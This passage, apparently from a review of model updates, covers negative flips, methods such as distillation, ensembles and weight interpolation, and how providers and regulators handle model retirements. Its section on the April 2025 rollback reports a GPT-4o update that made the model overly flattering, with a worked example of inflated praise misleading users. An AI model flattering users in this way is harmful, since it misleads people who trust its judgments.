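The bracket is 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' usual settings, α = 1 and β = 5, an example the old version got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. They trained the same network twice on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals.

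| Training of the new model | ImageNet errors | ImageNet negative flips | iNaturalist errors | iNaturalist negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |

Giving extra weight to examples the old model got right barely helped on ImageNet and worsened results on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a weight that was large enough without causing the network to memorize its training examples. Training the new model to imitate the old one on all examples left 3.9% negative flips on ImageNet, compared with 5.3% when it imitated only the correct predictions. Their explanation is that the new model has to be trained on the old one's behavior in all cases to learn it. Imitating every example but emphasizing the old model's successes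 too heavily raised negative flips to 6.9%, at β = 20.

The two groups probably disagree because their old models differed so much in quality. Yan and colleagues' old network was as good as the new one, so copying it sacrificed little accuracy, and its scores for 1,000 categories contain far more information than a yes or no. When they moved to a larger network, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, extra weight worked better, cutting flips from 4.9% to 3.8% and lowering the error rate from 25.9% to 24.4%. Focal distillation cut flips further, to 2.9%, but raised the error rate to between 26% and 27%.

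*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example of what copying a weak model can do. The old network had been trained on only 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Focal distillation trained the new network to resemble it, which reduced negative flips from 14.1% to 5.5% but raised the error rate from 24.7% to 40.0%.

### Averaging out chance

Many negative flips come from randomness in training, so a developer can remove them without looking at the old model. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts, so their random differences tend to cancel. When Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and new ResNet-18 with ensembles of 16 networks, negative flips on ImageNet fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, even though neither ensemble had any information about the other. The error rate also fell, to 26%, but the system has to run 16 networks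 for every image.

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect with a short calculation. Before a network chooses a category, it gives each one a raw score. Let the scores from one kind of network vary around a mean μ₁ with variance Σ₁, and those from another around μ₂ with variance Σ₂. The difference between two ensembles of m networks each then has

mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/m.

For two ensembles of the same kind of network, the mean difference is zero and the remaining difference shrinks as the ensemble size m grows, so flips can almost disappear. If the networks have different designs, the means usually differ, and averaging more networks doesn't remove that difference. In the experiments, flips between different designs leveled off above zero.

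To avoid running an ensemble, Zhao and colleagues trained a single network to copy the average scores of eight networks. They copied only the ten highest-scoring categories, because a flipped prediction is nearly always one of those. For an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the method reduced negative flips from 4.3% to 2.1% and errors from 24.7% to 23.1%. It doesn't use the old network, so it also suits a long series of updates. In a chain of three networks, every pair had about 2% negative flips instead of about 4%.

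The best figures require the old network to have been trained in the same way, which raised its error rate slightly, from 30.2% to 31.0%. If the old network had ordinary training, the developer can add a penalty when the new network differs from it. With that penalty, the flip rate was about 2.5%.

### Blending versions and overwriting old answers

When an update only adds training data, there is a simpler method. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start from the old model, train it further on the old and new data together, and then mix the two sets of internal weights:

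mixed weights = α × old + (1 − α) × new.

If α is 0.25, a weight of 0.2 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one becomes 0.5. The higher α is, the more the mixed model behaves like the old version. The researchers tested this on requests to voice assistants, banking questions and news articles, with updates that added either examples or categories. In all but one experiment, some mixture matched the accuracy of an ordinary update with significantly fewer negative flips, at best about a third as many. The mixed model takes no more computation to run than the new one, but the two versions need the same internal structure so that each new weight has an old one to pair with.

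A developer can also leave the models alone and decide, answer by answer, whether to accept a change. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, consider a large store of predictions, such as the tags that make a photo collection searchable. Nobody knows the right tags. As each new model arrives, their method uses the models' known accuracies to update the probability of every possible tag. The most cautious version of the method replaces a stored tag only if

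P(new tag is right) / P(stored tag is right) > c,

where c is how much worse a negative flip is than a positive one is good.

Suppose an 80%-accurate model has tagged a photograph "dog", and a 90%-accurate model then tags it "wolf". If the photograph must show one or the other, both are equally likely, and the models' errors are unrelated, the odds for "wolf" are (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.1), or 2.25 to 1. With c = 2, the tag changes because the odds exceed c. With c = 10, it stays "dog" until another 90%-accurate model also answers "wolf", which raises the odds to about 20 to 1. In the earlier example of ten identical patients, dissonance followed the same rule with c = 1 + λ.

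Träuble and colleagues ran 17 image models over 25,000 ImageNet photographs, one after another, starting from an accuracy of about 56.5%. Always taking the newest model's answer caused 24,214 negative flips and ended at 79.2% accuracy. The cautious rule, with c = 10, caused 2,112 and ended at 77.0%, so it kept nine-tenths of the improvement with less than a tenth of the flips. This held even though image models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, contrary to the method's assumption.

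The rule works better for stored predictions than for new cases. A patient who arrives today has no stored prediction, so a hospital would have to keep running the old models alongside the new one. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one network on the rule's choices, but that network had slightly more negative flips than a network trained the ordinary way (4.6% against 4.3%).

### Methods for language models

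*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extended distillation and ensembles to BERT, using seven tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its distillation penalty applied only to training examples that the old model had got right and the new model was currently getting wrong.

| Average negative flips | Same BERT, retrained | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
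| Ordinary training | 4.31% | 4.57% |
| Distillation from the old model | 2.99% | 2.91% |
| Ensemble of five | 1.90% | 3.63% |

On average, the ensemble worked better when the two versions differed only by chance, and distillation worked better when the model itself had changed. This fits the calculation in *ELODI*, because averaging can't remove a systematic difference between two models. Some individual results were worse than the averages suggest. On one large task, distillation raised flips in the retrained BERT from 3.6% to 4.3%.

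Some language tasks have answers with many parts, such as a grammatical analysis of a whole sentence. For these tasks, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes re-ranking, in which the new model produces several possible answers and the old model's scores are used to help choose among them.

*MUSCLE* (2024) covers the common case where a company adapts a general language model to its own task by training a small add-on, called an adapter. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* trains that new adapter further, one word or word fragment at a time. The training keeps the adapter close to the ordinary new version where it predicts the next word or fragment correctly, and pulls it toward the old version where it doesn't.

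In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips on a multiple-choice test of language understanding from 10.3% to 6.1%, a drop of about 40%. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, whereas the ordinary update had added only 0.2 points. The paper suggests that the adapter combined knowledge from both versions. The higher accuracy explains part of the drop in flips. Total errors fell by about a quarter, so flips would have fallen by a similar proportion even if the remaining errors had been no more familiar to users.

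The method helped much less where the new model was already far better. Flips on the same test fell by 5% in one update of Microsoft's small Phi models and rose by 8% in another. On school mathematics, the old model solved only 3% of the problems, so the new model had almost nothing to learn from it, and copying it reduced the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%.

*MUSCLE* also argues that when neither version can solve a problem, the new one should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to cope with it. For example, a clerk who knows that a program always confuses two departments can quickly correct the error. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that users never noticed.

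Researchers developed all these methods on models that are small or old by current standards, so the percentages above may not carry over to today's largest models. The *MUSCLE* experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and left out updates that change the model's vocabulary, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* continued the work in 2025 for updates that add categories. A company that rents one of those largest models over the internet often can't retrain it, but it could still compare stored answers with new ones before replacing them.

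### Fitting the update to one user

The dissonance penalty covers every case the old model got right, including those a given user never relied on. The imaginary doctor needs this protection only for elderly patients, because she reviews the other cases herself. Martinez, Gal and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the kinds of cases a given user has met (*Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, 2020).

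Their objective has four parts: the loss on all users' cases, the loss on those the old model got right, and the same two losses for the individual user's cases alone. Including different combinations of these parts gives eight personalized versions. For each user, the method tests all eight on held-out cases and keeps the one with the best tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy, measured by the area under the tradeoff curve.

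On two datasets about students answering exercises, gains over ordinary dissonance averaged 23% and 21%, but the median gains were only about 10% and 4%. One student's tradeoff improved by 307%, while three of the ten students in each dataset did worse, by as much as 12%. Choosing among the versions was essential, because training only on a student's own history made one tradeoff 156% worse. Personalizing to groups instead of individuals gained 13% on income data grouped by family role and 5% on recidivism data grouped by race.

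The "users" in these experiments were students whose answers the model predicted. They didn't take its advice and had no mental model for the update to preserve. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones, and the researchers shuffled each history to make that true. If a doctor moved to a children's ward, for example, her update would be tailored to the patients she used to see.

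### Should developers train for compatibility?

*MUSCLE* mentions, but does not test, the risk that the new model may inherit the old one's biases. Copying the old model's wrong answers is an obvious way for this to happen, but dissonance can also favor one group. If the old version was right for 90% of one group of patients and 60% of another, then with λ = 1 the average case has a weight of 1.9 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Training therefore gives more weight to cases from the group that the old version already served better. A developer can correct this by giving the groups equal total weight, and should in any case check accuracy and flips separately for each group.

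Compatibility training could also slow progress, since the new model may keep old answers it could have improved. In experiments, focal distillation usually raised the error rate a little, while distilled ensembles and *MUSCLE* often lowered it. Removing flips that come from chance doesn't reduce accuracy, so a developer can reasonably remove those first and use dissonance only if too many flips remain. But a team that trains every version to match the last one may keep an early model's behavior for years.

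Fewer of the old model's successes seem to survive when its replacement has a different design. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* found worse regressions in such updates. Xie and colleagues found that moving from BERT to ALBERT, a related model with a different design, flipped 6.9% of answers on one task from right to wrong while raising accuracy by 0.2 points. Weight interpolation is impossible in such cases, and distilled ensembles helped less. In a move from ResNet-18 to a transformer, a different type of network, they reduced flips only from 3.8% to 3.0%.

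Dissonance and focal distillation need only the old model's outputs, which are what users rely on, so the new model can have a different internal design. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with DenseNet-161, focal distillation reduced flips from 4.0% to 2.5%. Little is worth preserving if the old model was so poor that few people trusted it.

Bansal and colleagues also consider retraining the users instead. They point out that updates may be too frequent for this, change too many things at once, and be impossible to summarize in terms people understand. They regard the two approaches as complementary, because a more compatible update leaves users with less to relearn.

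It is also uncertain whether any of this training helps people make decisions. All the results above for retrained models come from test data, with nobody taking the models' advice. The CAJA results favored compatible updates, but the experimenters wrote Marvin's errors by hand, and the compatible update caused no flips. Real methods remove only some of the flips and leave the rest scattered. Under CAJA's payoffs, the reduction from 4.3 to 2.1 flips per 100 cases in *ELODI* would be worth a predicted 44 cents to a player who had accepted every old success, assuming the removed flips were on answers she would have accepted without checking.

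The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. After people had learned one model's weaknesses, researchers could give half of them an ordinary update and the other half an equally accurate update trained for compatibility. If the compatible update were more accurate, people might do better with it because it made fewer errors overall, which may also be why there were fewer flips in *MUSCLE*.

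## How providers and regulators handle changes to deployed models

A new version will usually make some of what users have learned incorrect, even if its developer trained it for compatibility. The developer can still decide when people move to it, how long they can keep the old one, and what to tell them about the difference. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives 18 design rules, including to update cautiously, limiting disruptive changes, and to inform users when a system adds or updates its capabilities. The researchers had 49 design practitioners check the rules against 20 popular products. This tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules, not whether following them improves users' decisions. Read literally, the rule about informing users also doesn't cover new failures, which users most need to hear about.

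Developers have several ways to put such advice into practice.

| Practice | Effect on what users have learned |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | Protects it until the version retires |
| Overlap between old and new versions | Delays the break, unless users compare the two |
| Retirement notice | Delays the break and leaves time for testing |
| Change log | Helps users relearn if it describes where the errors are now |
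| Gradual rollout | Delays the break for most users and limits the harm if the developer notices it |
| Rollback | Restores the old error boundary after some users have met the new one |

### Keeping a version through an API

Companies that build software on a language model usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The software specifies the model by name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many providers also offer aliases, general names that they redirect to newer versions. Google's auto-updated aliases move to each new stable Gemini model without any change to the customer's code. Companies that use a fixed name instead of an alias can decide for themselves, within limits, when to update.

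*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two listed which snapshots their aliases currently stood for. One alias, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

A model's behavior can change even when its name is fixed, because the provider can change the safety filters or other software around it. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one covered by its published safety tests. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, came closer by identifying each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a different deployment has a different code. These findings cover what providers disclose, not how often they change a model silently.

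Fixed versions also expire. The three largest providers in this comparison have different rules.

| Provider | Policy on retiring models in the API |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models and 3 for specialized variants; possibly only 2 weeks for previews; exceptions for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models; "not sooner than" dates for active ones |
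| Google | Published retirement dates for stable models; requests to retired models typically return an error |

Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, about 14 months after the date in the model's name. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. The three months' notice is half what OpenAI's policy sets for generally available models, and the company's schedule includes no explanation.

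Customers can sometimes keep a model longer by switching hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. But the same model may behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

### What developers do with the notice

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Among the late changes that human coders confirmed, 40% were repairs, and the rest were mostly planned changes or cleanups, so about a third of all migrations were late repairs. The search probably overstates the problem because its terms included "shutdown" and the error "model_not_found", which developers who switched early and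 without trouble had less reason to mention.

Longer notice seems to help developers migrate on time, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13% were late. However, leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have made developers plan ahead. For another OpenAI model, with about six months' notice, 97% of migrations were late. Across 13 retirements, the link between longer notice and fewer late migrations was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Kim also reports a much more certain result from individual code changes, but those changes come from only about a dozen retirements.

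Few developers appear to have used the time to compare models. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Testing can take a lot of work because one request may involve several model calls, such as a safety check, a search and a final answer. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting each call when the model changes.

Providers notify developers about model changes, so the people who use these applications may hear nothing. They may not even see an error when an application fails. One application Kim found hid the failure and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

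### Consumer products

People who use a chatbot directly have less control than API customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT in March 2026, but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027.

A request to a retired API model normally fails, which is disruptive but hard to miss. Existing ChatGPT conversations instead continue with a newer model, as do custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users still get answers, but what they know about the old model's errors may no longer apply. Large organizations have somewhat more protection, because a setting described in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* restores selected older models for a limited time.

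The other users could learn what changed from change logs, but these usually describe launches. Eight of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied kept public logs, yet only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in the behavior of existing versions. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. In the release notes for its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promised more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats. Users can't tell from such a description which answers have become worse.

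### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that users lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. API customers kept access to the old models.

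Users protested immediately. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. By August 12 it was in the menu for all paying users, and he said the company would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He wrote in a post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

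OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of the second removal, announcing on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now had some of what people liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates demand if it includes free users, who couldn't choose it. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3.

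The API was only a partial substitute. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that OpenAI had offered the later ChatGPT version there under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which it removed on February 17. OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version. Customers could still use the November 2024 snapshot, but it was not the model ChatGPT users had most recently learned to work with.

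The protests are not evidence that the update broke users' mental models, because users can miss a model's warmth without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from August 2025 with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6.3% described both. Some users called the model a friend and said they were grieving, and their loss may have been serious.

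The posts about work are more relevant because some users had spent considerable time learning GPT-4o's quirks and developing prompts that suited it. That knowledge could have included where the model failed, but Lai didn't test whether it was accurate or whether people made more mistakes with GPT-5, so the posts aren't evidence that the update made users' decisions worse. Nearly half of the work posts also expressed attachment, and all the posts came from only 381 accounts.

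A technical fault may explain some of the complaints about quality. GPT-5 in ChatGPT automatically chose which model would answer each request, and Gizmodo reported that Altman blamed a breakdown of this switcher for GPT-5 seeming "dumber". Even a working switcher can make it harder for users to learn where errors occur. If similar questions go to models of different ability for reasons users can't see, the errors will look random to them.

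Users who chose GPT-4o after its return could still get answers from another model. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen.

### The rollback of April 2025

A few months before the replacement, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began rolling it back three days later. In a follow-up post, the company said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. A gradual rollout therefore protects users only if the developer measures the right thing, and user approval can be a poor measure because people may like answers that flatter them.

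An update that makes a model more agreeable can also make its praise less reliable for users who had good reason to trust it. Suppose that half of a user's business plans are good, and that the old version endorses 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A plan it endorses then has an 80% chance of being good. If an update raises these rates to 95% and 80%, an endorsed plan has only a 54% chance of being good. The praise looks the same as before, so the user has no reason to discount it.

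The rollback restored the old behavior quickly, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made. A quick rollback also requires less relearning than a slow one, because fewer users will have adapted to the new version.

### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make the changes covered by the plan without a new application.

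The FDA's guidance, which it finalized for AI devices in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

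Under the guidance, the device's labeling should also tell users that it uses machine learning and has such a plan, so they know that its performance may change. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labeling to describe the change and the device's current performance, and explain how it will inform users, for instance through a version history.

The tests in the plan determine whether this protects the imaginary doctor. Her new classifier would pass if the plan required only 95% accuracy overall, but fail if it also required that accuracy not drop for any age group. A plan could also limit the number of negative flips. The labeling would help her most if it reported performance by age.

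### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Before selling one, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must describe any planned changes, and their effect on performance, in the instructions for the organization using the system. A hospital would receive this information, but its doctors would depend on the hospital to pass it on.

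The Act gives less guidance on changes to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's threshold for a substantial modification is based on computing power and applies mainly to further training. A new filter or set of hidden instructions could change a chatbot's answers while using far less computing power than the threshold. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers also update their documentation when responses to a fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, and log every change to components such as filters and instructions. This would make silent updates easier to notice but wouldn't show users where the new errors are.

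### The case against keeping old versions

Keeping an old model available also keeps its errors, some of which are dangerous. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that providers may keep models with known safety faults to avoid upsetting attached users. GPT-4o had such a fault. OpenAI had acknowledged, in a post Willison quotes, that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Old models also use computing capacity that could run better ones, and Anthropic gives capacity as its reason for retiring them.

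These are good reasons to retire versions eventually and to withdraw a dangerous one at once, but weaker reasons to remove every old model without notice. Experienced users may know how to work around a model's ordinary errors, whereas new users don't and have no habits to protect. A provider could therefore start new users on the new version and let existing users use both for a time, while fixing urgent security faults for everyone. Platformer similarly argues for at least several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

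Overlap between versions is useful only if users can discover the differences before it ends. Suppose that 5% of a user's cases are negative flips and she handles 20 cases each working day. If she runs every case through both versions and can check the answers, she will see about ten flips in two weeks and 43 in 60 days. If she uses only the old version until the last day, she will see none before then. Ten flips may reveal one simple pattern but are probably too few to reveal several.

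Even regular use may not be enough to learn a model's pattern of errors when versions last only a few months. GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for four months, or about 85 working days. To see as many errors as the CAJA player needed by the time it was removed, a user would have had to check about two answers every working day if the model was right 95% of the time, and nearly 11 if it was right 99% of the time.
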